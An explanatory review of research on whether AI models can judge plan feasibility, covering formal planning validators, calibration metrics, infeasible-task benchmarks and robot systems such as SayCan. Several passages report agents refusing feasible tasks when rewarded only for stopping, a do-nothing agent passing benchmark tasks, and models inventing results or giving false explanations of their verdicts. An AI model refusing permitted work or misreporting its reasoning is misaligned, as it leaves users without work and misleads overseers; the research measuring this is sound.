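# Can AI models judge whether a plan is physically and practically feasible?

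## What does it mean for a plan to be feasible, and how is a judge of plans scored?

A plan is feasible if the agent meant to carry it out could do so in the situation at hand, and would reach the goal within the stated limits of time, money and other resources. People now ask AI models to judge this. A robot's operator wants to know whether the next ten steps will work in a particular kitchen. A programmer wants to know whether a coding agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) can fix a bug, and a laboratory wants to know whether an experiment is worth running. Feasibility also matters in oversight, where a person or a second model has to approve or stop what an AI system proposes.

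Research on feasibility covers three activities: making a plan, judging a plan someone else made, and stopping when an instruction turns out to be impossible. A model can be good at one and poor at another, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

### Four questions about a piano

Suppose someone wants to get an upright piano into a third-floor flat by Friday, with €400 and two friends to help. The plan is to hire a van, book the building's loading bay, load the piano, drive it over and carry it up the stairs.

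In one sense, a plan is feasible if the rules allow each step. A fact that must hold before an action can go ahead is called a precondition. For example, if a building admits vans only to a booked bay, the bay must be booked before the van arrives. Checking a plan in this sense means going through the steps in order, updating the situation after each one, and checking whether the next step's preconditions hold. If someone has written down all the rules, the result is a proof, and a program called a validator can produce it.

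A plan to move a piano through a stairwell is physically possible only if the piano can get round the landing. Roboticists call the formal version of this the Piano Mover's Problem, which Steven LaValle sets out in *Definition of basic motion planning*. It consists of a world, a region of obstacles, a rigid body and the space of all positions and orientations that the body could take. The walls rule out some of those positions and orientations, and the piano gets through if an unbroken path through the rest joins start to finish. Schwartz and Sharir's 1983 "piano movers" paper gave an algorithm for the two-dimensional case that either finds such a motion or establishes that none exists. Its worst-case running time grows with the fifth power of the number of walls, so doubling the walls can mean 32 times the work. Calculation can therefore settle the question for a floor plan, but somebody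 has to measure a real stairwell first, and measurement leaves some properties unknown. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while its mass and friction remain uncertain.

Whether a plan is feasible depends partly on the agent carrying it out. Four professional movers with straps can carry a piano that two friends cannot. An affordance is what a particular body can do with a particular object in a particular situation. Gao and colleagues give an example with robots, in which one arm can make a motion that is beyond another arm's reach.

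Inspecting a plan can't settle whether it will succeed within the time, money and cooperation available. In a move, for example, the van firm may cancel or a friend who is helping may fall ill. The best available evidence is how often similar moves finish on time, plus whatever is special about this one, and the result is a forecast. A 70% forecast of finishing on time isn't wrong just because the move finishes late, and it takes many forecasts to show whether the forecaster is any good.

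Philosophers disagree about what "feasible" means. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, lists accounts on which it means achievable without undue burden, possible in some special sense, likely to happen, or likely to happen if the agent tries. The last two differ in the case of a strong friend who would rather stay on the sofa than carry a piano. The friend probably won't carry it, but would probably succeed if they tried. Southwood also notes a standard objection to the simple likelihood account, that people would have no duty to do anything they were unlikely to do. Tests of AI models mostly avoid the dispute, because someone attempts the plan and the tester records whether it worked. The agent's own reluctance therefore doesn't affect the result, but other people's reluctance still counts as an obstacle.

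A feasible plan needs a yes to all four questions for every step. If ten steps each work 95% of the time, independently of one another, the whole plan works only about 60% of the time. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this all-or-nothing standard to travel planning. An itinerary passes only if every flight and hotel exists, the traveller can get from place to place in time, the total stays within budget, and the plan meets needs that follow from who is travelling, such as an elderly person or a family with children. In July 2026 the best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, invented nothing on 94.9% of the solvable tasks and produced physically workable schedules on 86.3%, but met every requirement on only 46.2%. The median model's score was 6.6%. Qi and colleagues made up all the flights, hotels and prices, so fixed rules could settle questions that would partly require forecasting for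 a real trip.

### Impossible tasks and bad plans

If the piano is wider than every opening into the flat, no plan will work and the task is infeasible. If two friends are too weak to move it but professional movers would fit the budget, the task is feasible but the plan is bad. The right response is to stop in the first case and find a better plan in the second, so a judge that only answers "no" leaves out whether the task or the plan is at fault.

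TREK contains both situations. In 267 of its 800 requests, no itinerary can work because the traveller insists on a hotel that does not exist, no flight serves a required leg, or the budget is too small for even the cheapest possible trip. GPT-5.6 refused 97.0% of these and named the right cause, but it failed more than half the time when planning trips that were possible.

The two claims also need different evidence. One working plan proves that a task is feasible, but showing that it is infeasible means ruling out every plan, including those nobody has thought of. A model's failure to find a plan therefore proves very little. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) build infeasible test tasks in *HERA* by starting from a task with a known solution, changing the environment to block it, and then checking separately for unintended ways round the block. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes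 a method that takes less work, which is to remove the tools that every successful run had used, though an untried route might still work without them.

Whether a plan is feasible also depends on the agent carrying it out. *Defining Boundaries* (Zhang, Xu and Cai, 2024) counted "Book a flight for me next month" as infeasible, which was correct for the text-only models it covered, but an agent with a browser and a payment card can do it. Some tests apply the term more broadly. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks with conflicting or missing requirements among its blocked tasks, although a single reply from the user might unblock them.

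### Knowing and saying no

A model can recognise that a task is impossible and still carry on. Chen and colleagues measured recognition and action separately. They altered ordinary command-line tasks to make them impossible, for instance by asking for eleven recovered records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks (84.4%), but it also stopped as required, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26 (40.6%). The second score combines several requirements, so the 44-point gap does not measure failure to stop alone.

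Older models show something similar. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how confident it was that a text-only model could do a task, its answers separated feasible from infeasible tasks almost perfectly. But when GPT-4o was given infeasible requests with no hint that they might be infeasible, it refused only about 58% of them. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the model and the dataset both changed. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) reports a possible reason why a model might recognize an impossible request but not refuse it. Before the model had written a word, a single direction in its internal activity indicated whether a question was formally impossible, and this direction was nearly unrelated to the one for refusing harmful requests. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may therefore do little to make it refuse impossible ones,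 though the evidence comes from unanswerable questions and not from plans.

### One hundred plans

A judge who only accepts or rejects plans can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is approving the move when the piano will jam on the landing, and a false rejection is telling the owner to give up when the piano would have fitted. How much each error matters in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of plans in the group that succeed. If 30 of 100 such moves succeed, the base rate is 30%.

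Suppose a judge reviewing those 100 plans accepts 90% of the ones that would work and rejects 60% of the ones that would fail.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan would work | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Plan would fail | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The judge approves 55 plans, and 28 of them (51%) fail. That is probably worse than someone would expect if they knew only that it approves nine out of ten good plans. Its rejections are much more reliable, since only 3 of the 45 rejected plans would have worked.

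The share of the same judge's approved plans that succeed also depends on the base rate of good plans. With a base rate of 70%, it would accept 63 good plans and 12 bad ones, so 84% of the plans it approved would succeed. With a base rate of 10%, it would accept 9 good plans and 36 bad ones, so only 20% would succeed. A result from a test where half the plans are good therefore does not carry over directly to a setting where most of them are bad.

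Overall accuracy is a poor summary here because the judge assesses 27 + 42 = 69 plans correctly, while a judge who rejects every plan would assess 70 correctly.

### Judges who give probabilities

Many tests ask the model for a probability instead of a verdict, and then two qualities matter. The first, discrimination, is how well the judge's scores separate plans that succeed from plans that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn success scored higher than a randomly drawn failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that gives the successful piano move 60% and the failed one 40% does as well on that pair as one that gives them 6% and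 4%.

Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual success rates. If 70 of every 100 plans rated at 70% succeed, the judge is calibrated at that level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the extreme case of a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its stated probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

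Two measures of calibration recur in this literature. To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If every plan rated at 90% falls in one bin and 50% of them succeed, the gap is 0.4. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 if the plan fails and 0.01 if it succeeds. Lower is better for both measures. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a judge can push ECE towards zero just by predicting the average success rate for every plan, and ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The Brier score is sounder because a judge minimises it only by stating the true frequencies.

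Three judges scored on the hundred plans show how these measures can differ. The first assigns a 90% chance of success to every plan it accepts and 10% to every plan it rejects. The second accepts and rejects the same plans, but its percentages are corrected to match the observed success rate of each group. The third gives every plan the base rate.

| Stated probabilities | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
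|---|---|---|---|
| 90% if accepted, 10% if rejected | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.258 |
| 49% if accepted, 7% if rejected | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.165 |
| 30% for every plan | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.210 |

The lazy judge has a better ECE and Brier score than the overconfident one, but it is useless for choosing between plans. Correcting a judge's probabilities for overconfidence improves its calibration without changing how it ranks the plans. In general, overconfidence is fairly easy to correct once it has been measured, whereas poor discrimination requires a better judge or more information.

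Real systems can also be well calibrated but poor at discrimination. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed patches that the same model had written for 100 coding tasks. The patches succeeded 35% of the time, but the model's average estimate was 73%. A standard statistical rescaling reduced the ECE to 0.01. The AUROC was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the estimates can raise it. Discrimination is better in an example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), but a model with a well-calibrated confidence signal still has to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

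When an outcome is a matter of degree, such as how late a project finishes or how large an effect an experiment finds, researchers often report a rank correlation. This compares the judge's ordering with the true one and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A judge who puts five removal firms in the right order from fastest to slowest scores 1 even if every predicted time is a day too short. If the judge swaps two neighbouring firms, the score falls to 0.9 on Spearman's version of the measure.

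### Why a test needs feasible cases

If a test contained only the 70 plans that fail, the judge in the first table would score 60%. A judge that rejects every plan would score 100% without reading any of them, and its results would be identical to those of a perfect judge.

Benchmarks have accidentally rewarded this kind of habit. In *τ*-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the correct outcome of some tasks is an unchanged database. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks.

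The remedy is to test each infeasible case alongside a feasible counterpart. Luo and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 60 matched pairs, each placing the same request in one environment where it can succeed and one where it cannot. After they added an instruction about when to abstain (decline to act), GPT-5.6-Luna's correct stops rose from 61.7% to 68.3% (four more), but its completions of the feasible tasks fell from 68.3% to 63.3% (three fewer). The share of pairs in which it got both halves right fell from 48.3% to 46.7% (one fewer). Testing only the infeasible cases would have shown the gain and missed the loss. These differences are too small to prove that the instruction did harm, but they are enough to doubt that it improved the model's judgment.

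Chen and colleagues found a larger drop in completed feasible tasks. They searched for better prompts and control code for GPT-5.5, and in one search they rewarded only correct stopping. On retail tasks not used in that search, completed feasible tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9, while correct stops stayed at 8 of 32.

Scoring by pairs reveals such habits, and *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired accuracy as its main measure. An agent that always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that refuses at random at a fixed rate r gets at most r(1 − r) of them right, which never exceeds 25%. Paired scores mix judgment with skill, however, because an agent can correctly judge a task feasible, attempt it and fail. Counting needless refusals separately distinguishes errors of judgment from failures of execution. When Chen and colleagues rewarded completed work as well as correct stopping, the resulting system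 solved 19 of the 32 feasible retail tasks and refused none, so all 13 failures were in execution.

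## Can models tell whether a formally described plan will run?

Formal planning covers only one of the questions about the piano, whether the rules allow each step. Once someone has written down every rule that matters, a program can grade any plan exactly. Much of the early evidence on whether language models can make or check plans comes from tests of this kind, because nobody can dispute the right answer.

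### Three blocks

The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. A PDDL description consists of a domain file and a problem file. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can be true and the available actions, along with each action's preconditions and effects (the facts it makes true or false). The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal.

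Blocksworld is the standard small example of a planning problem, in which a single arm moves blocks around a table one at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) uses the usual version with four actions. A block is "clear" if nothing stands on it and the arm isn't holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
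|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear, x is on the table, arm is empty | arm holds x | all three preconditions |
| Put down x | arm holds x | x is on the table, x is clear, arm is empty | arm holds x |
| Stack x on y | arm holds x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, arm is empty | both preconditions |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, arm is empty | arm holds x, y is clear | all three preconditions |

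Suppose block A is on block B, block C is on the table beside them, and the goal is to have B on C. A plan that overlooks A is to pick up B and stack it on C. VAL, the validator that most planning studies use, checks whether the listed facts meet the conditions for picking up B. B is on the table and the arm is empty, but A is on top of B, so VAL reports that step 1 fails because B isn't clear.

A plan that works has four steps, and VAL updates the facts after each one:

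| Step | Preconditions | Facts afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; arm empty |
| 1. Unstack A from B | all hold | arm holds A; B and C on the table; B and C clear |
| 2. Put down A | holds | A, B and C on the table; all clear; arm empty |
| 3. Pick up B | all hold | arm holds B; A and C on the table; A and C clear |
| 4. Stack B on C | all hold | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; arm empty |

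VAL then compares the last row with the goal and accepts the plan. If the plan had ended after step 3, every action would have been legal, but VAL would still have rejected it because B would be in the arm and not on C.

The verdict's accuracy depends on how well the rules describe the task. Under these rules, "pick up A" would also fail at the start, because the action applies only to blocks on the table and lifting A off B counts as unstacking. A person would probably accept the instruction anyway. The files also don't specify whether a real arm could grip the block, which robot systems determine with geometric checks.

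### A goal that no plan can reach

With the same blocks, no plan can achieve the goal "A on B and B on A", although either half is achievable alone. To finish by stacking B on A, the arm would have to be holding B while A was on B. But the arm can only lift a block that has nothing on it, and nothing can go on top of a block while the arm holds it. The same argument rules out finishing by stacking A on B.

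That proof is short because the rules contain a regularity that someone can spot. Without such a regularity, the fallback is to search every state the actions can reach. Three blocks allow only 22 states, 13 with the arm empty and 9 with the arm holding a block. Ten blocks allow about 59 million states with the arm empty, plus those with the arm holding a block. In general, n facts that can each be true or false allow up to 2ⁿ states.

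The validator checks a given plan by going through its steps once, without any search, so the work grows roughly with the number of steps times the number of facts. Deciding whether any plan exists is much harder in general. For standard propositional planning, where every fact is either true or false, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) note in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and no known method avoids a huge search in the worst case. Many impossible tasks are still as easy to recognize as the one with two blocks.

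Because checking a plan is computationally easier than finding one, researchers had reason to hope that a model too weak to find good plans might still catch bad ones. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, doubted that this argument applies to language models. Complexity theory describes algorithms that work through a problem. If a language model mostly retrieves text resembling answers it has seen, a check that takes VAL little computation may not be easy for the model.

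### GPT-4 as its own checker

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could improve its plans for 100 Blocksworld problems by critiquing them. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and then a separate prompt gave it the rules, the problem and the plan and asked whether the plan was valid. If GPT-4 judged the plan invalid, its criticism went into the next planning prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds, and the validator VAL then checked the final plan.

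When GPT-4 both wrote and checked the plans in a loop, it got 55 problems right, compared with 40 in a single attempt. When VAL checked GPT-4's plans instead, the loop got 88 right. As the checker, GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid.

That 84% false acceptance rate overstates how often GPT-4 would approve a bad plan picked at random. Whenever GPT-4 caught a bad plan, the loop discarded it and asked for another, so most of the bad plans left at the end were ones it had missed. But someone relying on the loop would still receive those missed plans. GPT-4 approved 92 plans in total, and 41% of them didn't work.

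Stechly and colleagues then scored GPT-4's verdicts on 500 plans in ordinary Blocksworld and 500 in Mystery Blocksworld. The mystery version keeps the rules but replaces the names with misleading ones, such as "succumb" for an action and "pain" for a precondition. The new names don't change VAL's verdicts, which depend only on the structure of the rules.

| GPT-4's verdicts | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
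|---|---|---|
| 2023, final plans of the loop | 38 of 45 (84%) | 1 of 55 (2%) |
| 2024, ordinary names | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| 2024, misleading names | 2 of 397 (1%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |

When the plans used ordinary names, GPT-4 was a mediocre judge, but it did distinguish good plans from bad ones. (The published table gives an overall accuracy of 71.8%, but its error counts imply 82.4%.) When the names were misleading, GPT-4 rejected nearly every plan. Its accuracy was 79.6%, barely above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting all 500.

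GPT-4's explanations were also unreliable. Stechly and colleagues report that it often made false claims about whether an action's preconditions held. In the three-block example, a model might correctly reject "pick up B" but wrongly explain that the arm is full. A planner who emptied the arm in response would fail again at the same step. GPT-4's verdicts could also contradict its own reasoning. In a number puzzle from the same study, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression came to 24, as required, but still marked it wrong.

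### o1-preview and impossible towers

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early example of a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues tested it on PlanBench, a planning benchmark from their own group. The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, and the best earlier model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

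To test whether o1-preview could also recognise an impossible problem, they made 100 of the problems unsolvable by adding one more "x on y" condition to each goal. The prompts included the full PDDL, so the model couldn't reasonably take "on" to mean "somewhere above". It correctly called 27% of the problems unsolvable. It returned an empty plan with no explanation for another 19%, and a full plan that could not work for the remaining 54%.

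Replacing the names with random strings made the results worse. o1-preview identified 16% of the impossible problems and gave a full plan for 79%. It also called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. With ordinary names, its verdicts of "impossible" had been rare but always right. In an even mix of solvable and unsolvable scrambled problems, only about 58% of those verdicts would have been correct, which is little better than chance.

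The contrast between 97.8% and 27% is the clearest evidence from that period that a model can be good at making plans but poor at recognizing when no plan exists. This evidence covers only one model, now more than two years old, and one way of making problems impossible.

### Checking one step at a time

Some of GPT-4's trouble as a checker probably came from its instructions. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) built a similar loop in which one model both writes and checks plans, but their checking prompt spelled out the steps VAL follows. For each action, the model had to find the preconditions in the rules, check them against the current facts, and write down the new state. The paper was published in December 2025 but used models from October 2024.

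On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 85.5%, and a majority vote over five checks raised it to 89.3%. Using VAL as the checker gave 91.5%, so the model's own checking with voting worked nearly as well on these problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld.

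Bohnet and colleagues then tested the checking prompt with parts removed, on 1,000 somewhat larger problems of three to seven blocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about 56% of these before any checking.

| What the checking prompt contained | Correct after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The rules, the three-part procedure, and an instruction to verify every action | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 74.4% |
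| Only the instruction to verify every action | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan with step-by-step reasoning | 57.5% |

Checking achieved very little with the vaguest prompt. This suggests that the 2023 result does not show a fixed limit of language models, although the models (GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and the planning prompts also differed.

The result doesn't settle the matter. The loop's score mixes planning with checking, so it doesn't give a false acceptance rate to compare with GPT-4's, and false acceptances were still the most common cause of wrong plans. On a separate test set of three-to-seven-block problems, self-checking reached 79.5% and VAL reached 92.7%, so the model's errors lowered the score more there than on the smaller problems.

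A reviewer model also helped little in October 2026 experiments by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. They had four older models act one step at a time in simulated tasks, where a single illegal action ended the attempt. In one setup, a second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action. Illegal actions ended 67% of attempts at solvable tasks without the reviewer and 66% with it. The reviewer could read the history but couldn't look up the current state, so it often had to rely on the same possibly mistaken beliefs about the state as the model it was reviewing. It also vetoed enough proposals that 15% of attempts ran out of moves, compared with 0.6% without it.

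The original ACPBench separately tests seven kinds of reasoning used in planning, with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions across 13 planning domains. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025; updated February 2026) requires open answers and adds an eighth task, choosing an action that brings the goal closer. Programs grade the answers to all 1,040 of its questions.

In the validation task, the model must give the position of the first action that can't be carried out. Kokel and colleagues made each question by replacing one action in a working plan with an illegal one. o1-mini found the right position 78% of the time, compared with 70% for the open model GPT OSS 120B and 62% for GPT-4o. o1-preview scored only 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by exactly one position, which looks more like miscounting than a failure to find the fault.

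Every plan in the task is broken, so the scores measure only how well a model locates a fault it has been told to look for. Most of the models also had to answer within 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), which may not leave room to write out the state after every step.

### Frontier models against classical planners

The largest change since 2024 is in making plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; updated in 2026 with newer models) tests models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from a recent planning competition. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models got the PDDL files and no tools. Classical planners, which are programs that search for plans systematically, got 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

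| Planner or model | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner tested) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over Scorpion Maidu is narrow, and it was ahead in only four of the eight domains. It solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23 in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, but 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31 in Rovers, which involves planetary exploration. Still, two years earlier the best models had trouble with planning problems involving five blocks.

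Earlier models did badly when the names were scrambled, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Its reasoning traces show that in four domains it often recognised the familiar puzzle behind the random strings, which may partly explain the small drop. Recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the model lost seven tasks across those four domains and seven across the four where it never recognised the puzzle.

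Other models depend more on the names. In the same comparison, GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of Blocksworld's terms while leaving the problems otherwise identical. The language model they tested produced valid plans 67.5% of the time at first, but only 40.0% after the renaming. It never declined to answer, even when most of its plans were failing.

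Corrêa and colleagues compared language models with classical planners at writing plans, but didn't test whether the models could judge them. VAL checked every plan, and the study counted only the ones that passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, and the results don't show whether it could have identified its own failures, let alone errors in somebody else's plan. The study also reports no results on tasks without a solution. Still, it would be surprising if Gemini 3.1 Pro were as poor a checker as GPT-4 was in 2023, because writing a valid plan of several hundred steps requires keeping track of what is true after each one, which is most of what a validator does. When a sound classical planner fails, it returns no plan, whereas a language model can return a wrong one that looks finished. An outside checker can catch these wrong plans, but only where someone has written the rules down.

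### Recognising that nothing will work

Two ACPBench Hard tasks come close to this question. In one, the model has to name a fact that can never become true from the current state, or say that there is none. If such a fact is part of the goal, the task is impossible. GPT OSS 120B got 68% of these right and o1-preview 66%. In the other, the model has to name an action that can never become possible, and the best score was 13%.

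The two-block tower suggests why actions are harder. "A on B" and "B on A" are each reachable but can't both hold at once, so checking them one at a time misses the contradiction. An action usually has several preconditions, which must also hold together. Even the correct answers were often shallow. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "none" and four relied on the fact that a block can't go on top of itself.

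Newer small models show the same split. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran ACPBench Hard on open models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. A statistical model with two separate abilities explained the scores better than a model with one. Greater model size and longer reasoning improved performance at finding the faulty step in a plan and working out what an action changes, but neither helped much with working out what can never be reached. Using an agent that kept written lists of visited states and dead ends did not improve overall scores for seven of the eight models that could run it.

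The same study found that models' stated verdicts don't always reflect the information in their internal activity. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on that activity to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' verdicts were right 50% of the time.

The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave models 50 PDDL tasks, ten of which have no solution. One of the ten requires a circular tower, and in another the destination city's only truck is missing. The models received the rules in English, along with instructions for declaring a task unsolvable. They correctly did so in 32 of 360 attempts at impossible tasks (8.9%), and wrongly did so in one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. Of the 22 correct declarations from models that had to produce a whole plan at once, 13 were for a single task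 in which the robot's grippers could never pick anything up.

GPT-4o was again better at planning than at recognising impossible tasks. With its best prompt, it solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten impossible ones. The authors deliberately chose models that don't reason at length (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each), so the results are a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

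A search of preprints found no 2026 test of whether the strongest current models can validate a PDDL plan or recognise an unsolvable PDDL task. The nearest evidence on more recent models comes from other kinds of problem. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tool-use tasks with contradictory constraints. GPT-5 refused 80% of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 72% and Gemini 3 Pro 65%.

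Puzzles allow a stricter test, because a program can prove that a puzzle has no solution. A maze is a small planning problem in which only the traveller's position changes. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, made mazes impossible by blocking a junction that every route passes through. GPT-5.1 on a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 recognised 91% to 100% of the impossible mazes, depending on the model and the difficulty. They also solved 86% to 100% of the mazes that had a route, so they weren't just rejecting every maze.

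The same three models did far worse on competition mathematics problems in which Peng and colleagues had planted a contradiction, recognising only 21% to 43% of them. A model can establish that a small maze has no solution by trying every route, but it has to notice the contradiction in a mathematics problem. Recent models may therefore do well on PDDL tasks small enough to search completely and much worse on large ones, where recognising impossibility takes the kind of argument that ruled out the two-block tower.

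## How do robot systems check a plan against the robot and the room?

The rules of Blocksworld don't cover whether a real arm can grip a block. A robot in a kitchen needs to know whether it can grip each object it has to handle, and where each one is. Nobody has written these facts down in advance, so robot systems estimate them from camera images, past attempts and geometry.

The psychologist Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*. His example was a surface at an adult's knee height, which is a seat for the adult but not for a small child. Similarly, a human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one.

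### SayCan

A language model has learned a lot about cleaning up spills, but it has no information about the robot it is advising, so it might suggest a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents SayCan, a system built to deal with this problem. The robot had one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a library of short skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". Before each step, SayCan gives every available skill two scores.

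One score estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step. SayCan gives the language model (Google's PaLM) the instruction and the steps taken so far, then uses the probability the model assigns to each skill's description as the next line. Because PaLM only scores skills in the library, it can't propose using a vacuum cleaner unless the library contains a skill for that.

The other score estimates how likely the robot is to succeed if it tries the skill now. For picking things up, the score comes from a value function, which here is a neural network that takes in the camera image and the skill's description. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Because the rewards are 1 and 0, the average reward to expect from a situation equals the probability of success.

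SayCan multiplies the two scores, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product. The system then adds that skill to the text, takes a new image and scores everything again, until "done" comes out on top. Here is how the first choice might go after someone spills a drink, with numbers invented for illustration:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
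| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.333 |
| Go to the table | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.114 |
| Pick up the drink can | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 |
| Done | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge, but no sponge is in view, so finding one has the highest product. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.85, and the system would probably choose that skill next. The real system's answer to this request was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and stop.

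Some of the success scores were cruder than this description suggests. For picking up objects, Ahn and colleagues rescaled the network's output by hand, treating 0.2 as impossible and 0.5 as certain, so a raw output of 0.35 became a score of 0.5. They scored movement by distance on a scale of 0 to 100 metres, so everything in a kitchen scored close to 1. They assumed that putting an object down always works. They gave "done" a fixed score of 0.1 so that SayCan would choose it if nothing else looked possible. SayCan therefore ended a task in the same way whether it had finished or had run out of actions that looked possible, and it didn't tell the user which had happened.

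Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. A plan counted as correct if at least two of three human raters thought it would fulfil the instruction, and raters judged the robot's performance the same way.

| Setting (2022, with PaLM) | Correct plan | Carried out successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen where the robot learned its skills | 84% | 74% |
| Real office kitchen | 81% | 60% |

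Without the success scores, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on 11 instructions that depended on the current situation, such as whether the robot was already holding the can. So the success scores gave the language model information it lacked.

They were worse at predicting what the robot could do. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them.

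Both the language models and the robots have improved since these results. Some newer systems still divide the work in a similar way. The 2026 survey *Towards Agentic Robots* describes how Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reasons about the task and passes instructions in words to a separate model that moves the robot.

### Why good steps can make a bad plan

SayCan scores one step at a time from the current state, so it doesn't estimate whether the whole plan will work. Even if each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds only about 60% of the time, and a twenty-step plan about 36%. For a ten-step plan to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99% of the time.

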